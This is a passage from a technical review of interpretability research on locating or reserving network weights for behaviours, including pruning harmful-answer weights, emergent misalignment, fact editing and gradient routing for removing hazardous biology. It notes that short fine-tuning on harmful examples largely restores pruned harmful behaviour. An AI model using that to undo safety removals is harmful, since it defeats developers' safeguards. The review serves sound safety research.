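The OLMo rows are the most informative because they follow one model through successive stages of training. Orgad and colleagues infer that alignment training concentrates the ability to write harmful answers in fewer and more separable weights. But each stage also adds other kinds of training, and they acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could show which part of the training is responsible. Model size also seems to matter. Among Qwen models, the method failed with 1.5 billion weights, worked with significant side effects with 7 billion, and worked best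 with 14 and 32 billion.

If alignment training is the cause, training can change how separable a behaviour is. A model can learn to write harmful answers in a way that is hard to separate from everything else it does, and later training can make that ability easier to remove, even though nobody designed the training for that purpose.

The method also works on emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as dangerous medical tips, sometimes start to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Orgad and colleagues found the weights that contribute to the bad medical advice of a fine-tuned model, zeroed them in the original model, and repeated the fine-tuning. The model learned the bad medical advice as well as before, but the misbehaviour spread to other subjects less often. Experiments with risky financial advice and advice on extreme sports gave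 similar results. Some of these removals had side effects, including a significant loss of coding ability in one of the Qwen models.

### What the pruning left behind

Orgad and colleagues say they show that the weights they prune are necessary for the behaviour, but not that those weights are sufficient. If they keep only those weights and zero all the others, the model collapses, and they accept that the full mechanism must include general language machinery.

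The pruned weights were also necessary only to a limited extent, since a short round of fine-tuning on a few harmful examples largely restored the behaviour. So few examples can't have taught the models how malware works or which household chemicals are poisonous, so most of that knowledge must have survived the pruning.

The recovery was incomplete. Orgad and colleagues asked another language model to rate, from 1 to 10, how useful each answer would be to someone with bad intentions. The median was 9 for unpruned models given the same fine-tuning. The pruned models gave more answers that scored between 1 and 4. Some of these had the numbered steps and vocabulary of a harmful answer but no usable content. The original classifier often rated such answers almost the same as usable ones, so it may overstate how much of the behaviour returned.

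### Earlier searches for removable parts

Researchers have come much closer to Dar's ideal in small networks. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to do two additions modulo 100, a + b and c + d, each with its own inputs and outputs. They then froze the weights and trained an on/off switch for each weight to find the ones needed for a + b. Bayazit and colleagues later adapted this method for GPT-2. In a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps, zeroing the weights needed for a + b reduced accuracy on a + b from 100% to 2%, close to the 1% expected from guessing, while accuracy on c + d stayed at 100%. In a simpler feed-forward network, accuracy after zeroing was 20% on a + b and 94% on c + d.

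Ordinary training gave the recurrent network two separate sets of weights for addition, although one would have been enough. Csordás and colleagues suggest that training has trouble routing different inputs to the same weights without also changing the form of the data. When the network had to add and multiply using the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in between. Sharing seemed to depend more on common inputs and outputs than on the similarity of the tasks. In a language model, all behaviours use the same input and output vocabulary and the same residual stream, which is one reason not to expect results as clean as these.

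Csordás and colleagues also looked for weights that served only one class in networks that sort images into ten classes. Removing them sharply reduced accuracy on that class and barely affected the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network labelled many aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. The remaining features were those aeroplanes share with other classes.

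Copying weights into another model, instead of zeroing them, tests whether those weights are enough to produce a behaviour. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a language model on a task and then looked for the few changed weights that accounted for the improvement. They copied the new values of those weights into the original model, a step they call grafting. Fewer than 8,500 weights, about 0.01% of the model, recovered more than 95% of the fine-tuned performance.

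The graft recovers a somewhat smaller share of the fine-tuned model's accuracy when measured from chance. On one two-choice task, the grafted model scored 84.7% and the fine-tuned model 88.0%, a ratio of 96% counted from zero and 91% counted from chance. That is still a large share for so few weights. It is possible because the original model can already process language, and the graft only has to supply what fine-tuning added. Setting the other weights to zero, instead of leaving them at their original values, failed to preserve the skill even when 90% of the model's weights were kept.

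When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned a model on eight tasks together, the sets of weights for different tasks hardly overlapped, except between similar tasks such as two kinds of sentiment analysis. But as with alignment training, how the model learned a skill affected how easily researchers could isolate it. After fine-tuning on a single task with AdamW, a widely used optimizer, no small graft worked well. Adding a penalty for moving weights away from their original values made small grafts work again.

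Bayazit and colleagues' results on GPT-2 show most clearly that a clean removal can miss some of the weights responsible. In the smallest model, their method removed about 1.4% of the weights it searched, and the effect was very selective by the standards of a finished language model. For groups of facts from a dictionary database, perplexity on the target facts rose by 591, from an average of 162. Perplexity hardly changed on other facts, and on ordinary text it rose by 0.5 from 37.7.

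But when they repeated the search from different random starting points, the sets for the same facts had only 3–4% of their weights in common, as a share of all the weights in either set. Each set was enough to suppress the facts, so none of them can be the only one responsible. Removing three such sets together came closer to removing all the responsible weights, but again it also removed weights that other facts depend on. It raised the perplexity of the target facts about five times as much as removing one set did, and it raised the perplexity of other facts by 45, compared with less than 1 for a single set.

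Switching off whole neurons instead of single weights suppressed the target facts more strongly, but it was less selective, raising the perplexity of other facts by 22. Bayazit and colleagues suspect that superposition is the cause, though neurons that perform a single function used in recalling several facts would have the same effect.

The number of weights removed is a poor guide to how much of a model a behaviour uses. In the smallest GPT-2, suppressing at most a few dozen facts meant removing 1.4% of the searched weights, or roughly 600,000. Orgad and colleagues zeroed at most about 80,000 weights in a far larger model and disrupted harmful answers on every subject they tested. Removing a few weights can disable many behaviours if they all depend on those weights, as in Mistral-7B, where zeroing one weight broke the whole model.

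### When removal makes a model better

A change in other behaviours can be an improvement, though all of these experiments treat it as damage. *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, October 2026) proved that ordinary training can produce an attention head whose removal makes performance on one task perfect and quadruples the error on another.

Their model has three heads and learns two tasks. Three inputs, U, V and W, are each +1 or −1 at random:

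- In task A, the model sees U and V, and the right answer is b × V, so it should ignore U.
- In task B, it sees U and W, and the right answer is a × U + c × W.

The model multiplies each input by a coefficient and adds the results. It can't distinguish the two tasks, so it must use the same coefficient for U in both. Task A requires a coefficient of 0, and task B requires a coefficient of *a*. If the tasks count equally, a coefficient of *a*/2 gives the lowest total squared error. With *a* = 2, training sets the coefficient to 1, and each task has a squared error of 1.

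The coefficient for U is the sum of the three heads' contributions, and many splits would give the same total. Nguyen and colleagues prove that gradient descent from a small random start puts almost all of the coefficient in one head. Each head's contribution is roughly a product of four weights, and the slope for each weight is proportional to the product of the other three. A head that starts slightly ahead therefore grows much faster and supplies nearly the whole coefficient before the others have grown.

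The same thing happens separately for V and W, and each of the three inputs is equally likely to end up in any head. V and W each have a 2/3 probability of being in a different head from U, so U has a head to itself with probability 4/9. In that case, removing U's head sets the coefficient for U to 0 and leaves the other two almost unchanged. The error falls from 1 to 0 on task A and rises from 1 to 4 on task B.

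That head holds all of the coefficient for U and practically nothing else, so the use of U is about as well localized as anything could be. Neither task is localized this well, because both depend on the same coefficient. Its trained value is a compromise between them, so removing it has to change both. Better methods for finding weights wouldn't help, because the weights that hold the coefficient are already known. Something similar may be behind the refusals of financial questions. If alignment training balances complying against refusing, zeroing weights on one side would shift that balance for harmless requests too.

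The proof covers a deliberately simple model, and Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that it explains what happens in real ones. They did find, however, that removing heads can help real models. In three language models with about three billion weights each, they searched for up to three heads whose removal improved performance on a given task, then measured the effect on new questions. Performance improved in all twelve combinations of model and task, mostly by one to six percentage points. The largest gain was in SmolLM3, whose accuracy on arithmetic rose from 70.4% to 83.5%. The reported gains are only for the task each removal was meant to improve, so they don't show whether the model got worse at other tasks.

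## Does a successful removal or edit show where a behaviour was?

Most experiments on finished models infer that a behaviour was in certain weights because changing those weights changed the behaviour. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this inference on facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* and found that edits worked just as well in places where the facts didn't seem to be.

### Editing a fact in the wrong layer

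They used GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, and 652 facts that it knows. To find out where the model keeps a fact, they used a method called causal tracing:

1. The model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", to which it gives a probability of 0.923.
2. Adding random noise to the input numbers for "The Space Needle" cuts this probability to 0.001.
3. The experimenter keeps the noise but restores the original activations at one token in a few neighbouring feed-forward layers, and records how much of the lost probability returns.

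If restoring five layers brings the probability back to 0.462, half of the loss has returned, and those layers score 0.5.

Hase and colleagues then edited the facts with ROME, a method that adds a rank-one matrix to one feed-forward layer to make the model give a chosen false answer. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default, a choice based on average tracing results. But for many individual facts, the tracing scores peaked elsewhere, such as in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

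Edits to layer 6 worked slightly less well on the facts that tracing located there, though they should have worked best on those facts if a successful edit showed where a fact was stored. The correlation between tracing scores and edit success was −0.13 in that layer and close to zero in most others. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing scores raised this only to 94.8%.

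That comparison is a slightly unfair test of tracing, because edits reached more than 96% of the maximum score in every tested layer except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact without replacing it. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, and the tracing scores still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

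An edit that writes new values into a layer shows only that the layer can influence the answer. It can succeed even in a layer that contributes nothing to the original fact. Suppose layer 2 adds 3 to the score for Seattle, and layers 1 and 3 add nothing to the score of any city. An editor can make the model answer "Denver" by training layer 3 to add 5 to the score for Denver, or erase the fact by training layer 3 to subtract 3 from the score for Seattle. Both edits work, but layer 2 still adds its 3 points. Zeroing each layer in turn is a better test here, because only zeroing layer 2 removes those points.

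Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. They find this surprising, because later layers need the right input from earlier ones, and swapping layers badly damages a transformer. Their evidence covers short factual statements in English and models no larger than GPT-J.

### Editing random attention heads

An edit can work in almost any layer, perhaps because a whole layer is a large target. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with single attention heads. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 heads, using questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

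An earlier method selected the 16 heads whose activations best distinguish true answers from false ones. Adding a suitable direction to the output of these heads makes the model's answers more truthful. When Wang and Veitch made the same kind of edit to 16 random heads, the edit often had no noticeable effect, which seems like strong evidence that the selected heads are special.

But the method uses the same activations to select the heads and to compute the edit, so a head that distinguishes true from false poorly also gets a poor edit. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best rank-one edit they could find for each set of heads, rewarding the model for preferring true answers to false ones. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the selected ones, and both did nearly as well as an edit that could use every head in the model.

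They then edited 24 random heads, one at a time. Five of these edits worked as well as the unrestricted edit, though none of the five heads was good at distinguishing true answers from false ones. If that rate holds throughout the model, about 200 heads could each be mistaken for the location of truthfulness, but 24 heads give only a rough estimate. The selected heads kept a small advantage on a multiple-choice version of the test, so they may have some connection with how the model rates answers it is given.

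Experiments that only strengthen or silence existing neurons can have the same weakness. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Localization*, tested neurons that an earlier method had identified as storing particular facts in GPT-J, and compared them with equal numbers of random neurons:

| Change to activations | Expected effect on the right answer's probability | Identified neurons | Random neurons |
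|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | Rises | 85.1% of cases | 72.3% |
| Set to zero | Falls | 72.4% of cases | 82.6% |

Zeroing random neurons lowered the probability more often than zeroing the identified ones. The figures don't show how far the probability moved, so the identified neurons could still have had larger effects. The weights that Orgad and colleagues pruned did better in this kind of comparison, because zeroing random sets of weights left harmful answers unchanged.

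### When no single weight matters

The inference can also fail in the opposite direction, when a behaviour survives the removal of weights that contribute to it. Suppose a model has two copies of a circuit for the same fact, and either copy can produce the fact alone. Each copy is a chain of five weights and needs all five.

| Weights set to zero | Can the model still produce the fact? |
|---|---|
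| Any one of the ten | Yes |
| All five in one copy | Yes |
| One in each copy | No |

As in the earlier OR case, testing the weights one at a time suggests that none of them is responsible. Testing them in pairs works here, because 25 of the 45 pairs remove the fact. But a model with a billion weights has about 500 million billion pairs, which is too many to test them all.

Better ways of scoring one component at a time wouldn't help find completely dormant backups. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that such a backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect in the intact model as a component that does nothing. Its method therefore ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a set of components already known to matter. The candidates whose ablation effect grows the most are the most likely backups.

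Gong and colleagues tested this on the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to predict that John gave the milk to Mary. Removing the three main heads that supply the name lowered the model's margin by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of removing each separately. The new score ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score based on the intact model alone. When they instead first removed three other heads, chosen to do similar damage, the new score's success rate fell to about 40%. The score therefore depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

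The method needs a known set to start from. In the example with two copies, zeroing one weight in either copy makes all five weights in the other essential, so a second round of tests would find them. But every weight looks irrelevant in the first round, so an experimenter wouldn't know which one to zero.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and so might encourage backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect for single heads in models of several sizes and families, though the compensation was incomplete.

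Some behaviours seem to have no backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits in four models for distinguishing living from non-living things. After removing each circuit, the researchers searched again with the same method and found almost nothing that could do the task. The second search could still have missed a backup spread over many more connections.

### Opposition in the intact model

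Compensation sounds like a response to damage, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that its cause is present before any ablation. They had four models judge statements as true or false and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then varied the strength of this signal, λ, from 1 (its normal value) through 0 (no information about which verdict is right) to −1 (its value for the opposite verdict). For 68 of the 81 later components that the signal could reach, the contribution to the right verdict followed a straight line:

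contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes without the signal. The slope γ was negative in 52 of the 68, so in those cases the component works against the signal even in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

Suppose the main neuron contributes 5 to the score for the right verdict, and a counterweight contributes 0.5 − 2λ, where λ is the strength of the neuron's signal. In the intact model, λ is 1 and the total is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. Setting the signal to zero leaves only the counterweight's 0.5. The score falls by 3 rather than 5 because the counterweight stops subtracting 2. An observer might wrongly conclude that another component had made up the difference.

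In the GPT-2 circuit that predicts "Mary", seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test also followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. They selected their 81 components for promoting or suppressing words related to truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere in a model. A counterweight is often easier to find than a dormant backup, because removing it from the intact model usually raises the score.

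### Why patching and ablation can disagree

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, which copies a component's activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Researchers use both patching and ablation to show that a component matters, but *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves that the two methods can give conflicting results even when no other component compensates for the ablated one.

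Suppose a model answers "yes" if a score is positive and "no" if it is negative, and each component adds something to the score. One component contributes p on a first input and q on a second. Copying its activation from the first run into the second changes the second score by p − q. Ablating the component changes that score by −q. If the second score starts at −1, the two tests can give opposite verdicts:

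| p | q | Score after patching | Score after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 ("yes") | −0.5 ("no") |
| −2 | −2 | −1 ("no") | 1 ("yes") |

The first row comes from Khemais and describes a model with two or more such components. Patching any one of them changes the answer, but ablating any one does not. In the second row, the component does the same thing on both inputs, so patching cancels it out, much as neuroscientists cancel out the brain activity common to all reading.

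Patching measures what distinguishes two inputs, while ablation measures how much the answer depends on a component. A developer who wants to delete weights needs the ablation result, because deletion also removes the component's response to whatever the two inputs have in common.

The theory assumes that contributions are additive. Khemais tested it on small transformers trained on artificial tasks, and its predictions were less accurate when ablating one component had a larger effect on another.

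### Are there "the" responsible weights?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and 85 circuits did the task perfectly. They also took two different algorithms for the task and looked for places in the network that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 ways.

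Some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a superfluous part, since the test required only accuracy. But there can also be more than one minimal set. In the example with two copies of a circuit, an experimenter who finds one of the 25 pairs can say that these weights are responsible, but calling them "the responsible weights" would wrongly exclude the other eight.

In language models, the alternatives may have more in common. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after seeing A B C D and later A B C. The researchers used common tokens for some extractions and rare tokens for others, and repeated each extraction three times.

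The circuits contained different connections, even when they came from repeated searches using tokens of similar frequency. But circuits found with rare tokens generally worked on common ones too, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, the connections that appeared for most kinds of token recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search samples from a class of equally good circuits, and recommend keeping the connections that most runs select.

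They also ran a positive control. They trained small transformers to use two different rules and confirmed by ablation that different components carried out each rule. The same procedure detected the difference. This makes the procedure's failure to find different mechanisms for rare and common tokens more convincing, though it could have missed differences in units finer than whole heads and layers.

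Which components a circuit contains can depend more on the search method than on the task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used two methods to find circuits of attention heads and feed-forward layers for six tasks. On average, the two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of all the components in either circuit. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks shared 56%.

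### Rewording the question

If a set of neurons stores a fact, a search should find roughly the same set however the prompt is worded. Huang and colleagues checked this with 1,000 facts in GPT-J and five wordings of each, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" and "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is". They tried three methods, one that looked for neurons, one for layers and one for circuits. The overlap between the results for two wordings of the same fact averaged at most 37.3%.

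Which neurons are found for a fact seems to depend more on its wording for some facts than for others. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) calculated what share of the neurons found for any wording of a fact were found for more than one. In Llama-3-8B, all three of their methods placed 77% of facts in an inconsistent group, where this share averaged about 3%. Even among the other facts, it was less than 20%.

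They then zeroed the weights of these neurons. For the inconsistent facts, zeroing the neurons found for one wording scored 0.34 for erasing the answer to that wording, but only 0.04 for the other wordings. Zeroing the neurons found for all the wordings raised the score on the other wordings to 0.40, but also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text by 105%. An experimenter who tested only the original wording would have overestimated how well the removal worked and underestimated the harm a full removal would do.

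Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons are tied to the question rather than the fact. That may be right, but the methods could also be picking the wrong neurons, in which case the overlap would be low regardless of where the model stores the fact. To separate these explanations, researchers need cases where they already know where the fact is stored.

### Planting something to find

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) wrote a new piece of information into a small, known set of a model's weights, then checked whether five localization methods could find those weights. In a second test, they used the same methods to look for the neurons responsible for a text that the model had memorized in ordinary training. They then switched off the neurons each method identified and measured how much of the text the model forgot.

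The methods ranked consistently across the two tests, and those adapted from network pruning did well on both. This is good evidence for using deletion to compare methods when the right answer is unknown. All five methods showed some ability to find the right place. But even the successful ones picked out neurons that weren't specific to one memorized text, so they were better at finding all the responsible neurons than at finding only those neurons.

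A planted fact is also probably easier to find than a natural one, because the experimenters confine it to a few weights, whereas ordinary training can spread a fact over any number of weights and can produce backups. The known set also includes only the weights that changed, not the general language-processing weights that the fact depends on.

### Copying weights between models

Wang and Veitch's random heads worked because training could create a new solution in almost any of them. Weight patching, which Sun and colleagues introduced in April 2026, avoids this by copying existing weights from a specialized model into its base model. The behaviour in their main experiments was following formatting instructions, such as answering entirely in capital letters.

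1. They run the specialized model with and without the instruction and average the difference in the residual stream. This gives a direction that represents the instruction.
2. They measure how closely each model's stream matches this direction on the same input.
3. They copy the weights of one neuron or attention head from the specialized model into the base model.
4. They calculate how much of the gap between the two models this closes.

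If the match is 0.2 in the base model, 0.8 in the specialized one and 0.26 after copying a neuron, that neuron has closed a tenth of the gap.

In a model with three billion weights, copying activations identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights identified neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged the behaviour, but copying their weights into the base model restored little of it. Ablating the early neurons also did serious damage, and copying their weights restored much more. Sun and colleagues infer that the early neurons supply the signal and the heads collect it and pass it on. Ablation alone could have led researchers to attribute the whole behaviour to the heads.

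Weight patching can also miss two neurons that work only together, because copying either one alone has no effect, just as zeroing one of two backups has none. Such combinations may be common, since Sun and colleagues found that ablating a fairly small group of early neurons could cause a sudden collapse even though no single neuron accounted for the behaviour.

The method is also slow. Testing every neuron in the three-billion-weight model took about 25 hours per analysis. A gradient-based estimate, developed to save time, takes six seconds. It found 80% of the same top 1,000 neurons in that model, but only 49% in a model with 13 billion weights.

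Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the results are relative to the two models compared. Like Panigrahi and colleagues' grafts, copying can show only what specialization added. If a model learned a fact in its original training, there is usually no matching model that lacks the fact to copy into.

### Controls for a localization claim

The most common control is to remove a random set of the same size. Li and Subramani show why this isn't enough. In most of their tasks, removing a task's circuit did more damage than removing a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and layers. But removing the circuit for a different task could do almost as much damage. They repeated the experiment with circuits made of single neurons, and the results for one of their two search methods were:

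| Unit | Share of a typical example's circuit found in at least half of all examples | Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit rather than another task's |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and feed-forward layers | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The larger units recur from example to example, but mostly because every task uses them. The neurons are much more specific to the task, but few recur across examples. So finding the same units repeatedly doesn't show that a behaviour has its own weights, and finding task-specific neurons on some examples doesn't show that the search has located the weights for the whole behaviour.

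A convincing claim that a behaviour is in particular weights would need these controls:

- Remove random sets of the same size and type, and also sets found in the same way for other behaviours.
- Test the removal on wordings and inputs that played no part in the search.
- If the evidence is a trained edit, train edits of the same size in other places with as much effort.
- Repeat the search from a different random start and with a different method.
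- Search again after the removal to look for backups.
- Plant a known behaviour in the same model and check that the search finds it.

A developer who only wants to stop a behaviour from appearing does not need to find a unique set of weights responsible for it. Any set is good enough if removing it stops the behaviour on new inputs and has few side effects.

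## Can training keep a behaviour in weights chosen in advance?

Chang and colleagues tested search methods by planting information in a few weights they had chosen, so they knew where it was. Localization by design applies the same idea to ordinary training. Developers reserve some weights for a behaviour before training starts, then train the model so that the behaviour develops in them and nobody has to search for it afterwards.

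### Choosing which weights an example changes

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method behind most of this work. Gradient routing multiplies the gradients by a mask that depends on the example. The mask is 1 for weights that should update as usual on that example and 0 for weights that the example should leave unchanged. The forward pass stays the same, so every prediction still uses the whole network.

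In the small layer from the beginning, correcting the error on one example changed six of the eight weights and moved the first number from 7 to 6.31. Suppose that example is about viruses and the second neuron is reserved for that subject. If we mask the gradients of the first neuron, the same training step changes only three weights, all in the second neuron, and the first number falls to 6.73. Deleting the second neuron would then leave the first neuron's weights exactly as they were before the example.

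The reserved neuron also affects how much the other neuron learns later. Suppose the next example has the same input and target but no virus label, so no mask applies. The first number is now off by 0.73 rather than 1, and the slope for the −1 in the first neuron is 2.9 instead of 4, so that weight changes about a quarter less. If enough labelled examples come first, the reserved neuron corrects the whole error and the unlabelled example doesn't change the first neuron at all.

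Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. On their account, training on the labelled examples creates features in the reserved part that are useful for a broader subject. These features also help to predict related unlabelled examples, and because they have already reduced the error, the rest of the network doesn't learn the same features. Absorption matters because a developer can rarely label every document on a dangerous subject. Data filtering removes only the labelled documents, so the model still trains on any that the developer missed.

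There is some evidence that routing one token to a chosen part of a model can also localize related tokens there. Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 303 million weights and routed the token "California" to the first number in the residual stream in 13 of its layers. Afterwards, the tokens most closely aligned with that number included Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not routed.

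In another experiment, they tried to remove knowledge of forests from a small model trained on children's stories. They added neurons to some layers, routed tokens in stories about forests or trees to those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When some of the forest stories had no label, this removed more of that knowledge than filtering the labelled stories out of the training data did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. When every story had a label, filtering was the most robust to retraining. Routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and more so when they routed a larger share of the data.

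A rival design called DEMix, in which only one module per layer runs on each example, showed no absorption. This fits the explanation, because a module that doesn't run on an unlabelled example can't reduce the error on it.

A larger experiment shows that the reserved weights can also be used for general text. In a model with 0.7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on general web text. They then trained the model for 32 steps on web text and 20 steps on two biology documents, which reduced the increases to 0.18 on the biology text and 0.03 on the web text. The model had relied heavily on the deleted neurons for general text, but this brief training largely removed the need for them.

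### Keeping everything else out

Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, found the same problem in a network small enough to inspect. The network compresses each colour into four numbers, then reconstructs the colour from them. They used labels on about 83 of 96,064 training examples to encourage the network to represent red with the first number. Zeroing the weights for that number raised the error by 0.33 on red, but also by 0.34 on cyan. It did not affect lime or purple. Cyan is the opposite of red, so the network had probably stored it as a negative value of the same number.

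They then trained a version with five numbers and penalised use of the reserved one. The penalty was strong enough to keep out other colours but not labelled reds. In the best of 60 training runs, zeroing the weights still destroyed red and no longer affected cyan. Drawing a behaviour towards reserved weights helps to put all of it there, but training must also keep other behaviours out if those weights are to serve only that one.

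Selective gradient masking, from Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, does both. It divides the network into a reserved part and the rest, and treats three kinds of training data differently:

| Training data | Weights that run | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target subject | All | Reserved part only |
| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved part | The rest only |
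| Unlabelled | All | All |

The mask in the first row acts on the gradients and keeps the target subject out of the rest of the network. The mask in the second row acts on the weights, setting the reserved part to zero during the forward pass, so the network has run without that part many times before a developer deletes it.

The first mask also differs from the original method's, which blocked gradients at the neurons' activations. Blocking them there disturbed learning in earlier layers and still let the target data change the second weight matrix in each layer. Shilov and colleagues instead compute every gradient as usual and discard those for unreserved weights.

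### How much Spanish leaked?

They first tested the method on a model with 64 million weights, trained on children's stories in English and in Spanish translation. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons for Spanish. They then withheld the labels from some of the Spanish stories. With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, deleting the reserved weights left a model almost as bad at Spanish as one that had never seen any. Its English was slightly worse than that of a model trained on filtered data, and about as good as that model's had been 80% of the way through training.

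Leakage is learning about the target that ends up outside the reserved part. To measure it, Shilov and colleagues trained ordinary models on all the English stories and varying amounts of Spanish. These models show what loss on Spanish to expect from any given number of Spanish tokens, so a loss can be converted back into a number of tokens. In one run, 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the deletion, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens:

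leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Filtering has 100% leakage by definition, because an ordinary model learns from everything the filter misses. With up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, leakage in the 64-million-weight model stayed between 0.5% and 2%. Leakage was higher in smaller models, the smallest with 8 million weights.

With a leakage of 0.7%, probably more than 0.7% of the model's Spanish survived. Models improve fastest at the start of training, so the first million tokens teach much more than an average million.

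Some of the weights responsible for Spanish were also outside the reserved part by design. Many Spanish tokens never occur in the English stories, so Shilov and colleagues let the Spanish data update the table of weights that represents tokens at the model's input. The deletion doesn't change this table, but its rows for Spanish tokens are among the few weights in the model used almost only for Spanish, so a set containing "all" the responsible weights would have to include them.

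They also checked for absorption by measuring, with no masks, how strongly each language would update each part of the network. Relative to their size, the reserved weights received much larger updates from Spanish than from English. In the rest of the network, the updates from English were only slightly larger than those from Spanish. The reserved part does attract Spanish, but the size of the updates doesn't explain why the other weights learn so little of it. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates also matters.

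### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In their second experiment, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. They reserved one attention head and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles and another without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or environmental science.

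The table gives the compute penalty, the share of its training that an ordinary model could skip and still match the tested model's loss. A penalty of 99% on biology means that after 1% of its training, an ordinary model predicts biology articles as well as the tested model does.

| Test articles | Biology filtered out | Biology and related subjects filtered out | Selective gradient masking |
|---|---|---|---|
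| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography, history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

The negative penalties arise because the filtered models were trained with the same amount of computation, but on more text about the remaining subjects. The 5% figure comes from the paper's detailed results, while its introduction gives 6%.

The side effect of 5% or 6% on general subjects is small, but the 38% on subjects close to biology is large. Only a little of that 38% seems unavoidable. Filtering out only biology has a 7% side effect on those subjects, because a model learns something about medicine from biology articles.

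In a relearning test, the masked model needed 350 steps of further training to match an ordinary model at biology. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method for finished models, needed only 50. The two filtered models needed 325 and 350, so by this measure the biology was about as thoroughly absent from the masked model as if it had never read the articles. The one sign that some biology remained was that the masked model improved at it faster in the first steps than a biology-filtered model that was equally good at general subjects.

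The model was already bad at biology before the deletion, with a penalty of 85%, so most of the gap between it and an ordinary model was already there. That doesn't matter to a developer who never wants the knowledge, but it is hard to say that training localized something the model barely learned. Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version, with 256 reserved neurons per layer and some shared weights that all the data could update. This model learned much more biology, with a penalty of 30% before deletion, but it also kept more of it after deletion, when the penalty was 88%.

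### A module for each subject

A developer may want to give a virology lab a model that knows virology and the public one that doesn't. Filtering the training data would require training a separate model for each group. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) instead train a single model with removable parts, using a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules).

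Each feed-forward layer in GRAM has a large core and one small module per restricted subject. The layer adds the core's output to the outputs of whichever modules are switched on. Virology text, for example, runs through the core and the virology module. It always updates the module, but updates the core and the other shared weights only with a set probability. General text always updates the core, sometimes with a randomly chosen module switched on, so that the core works with modules on or off.

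They score each model by its compute ratio, which also converts a loss into an amount of training:

compute ratio = steps an ordinary model needs to reach this model's loss / steps it needs to reach its own final loss

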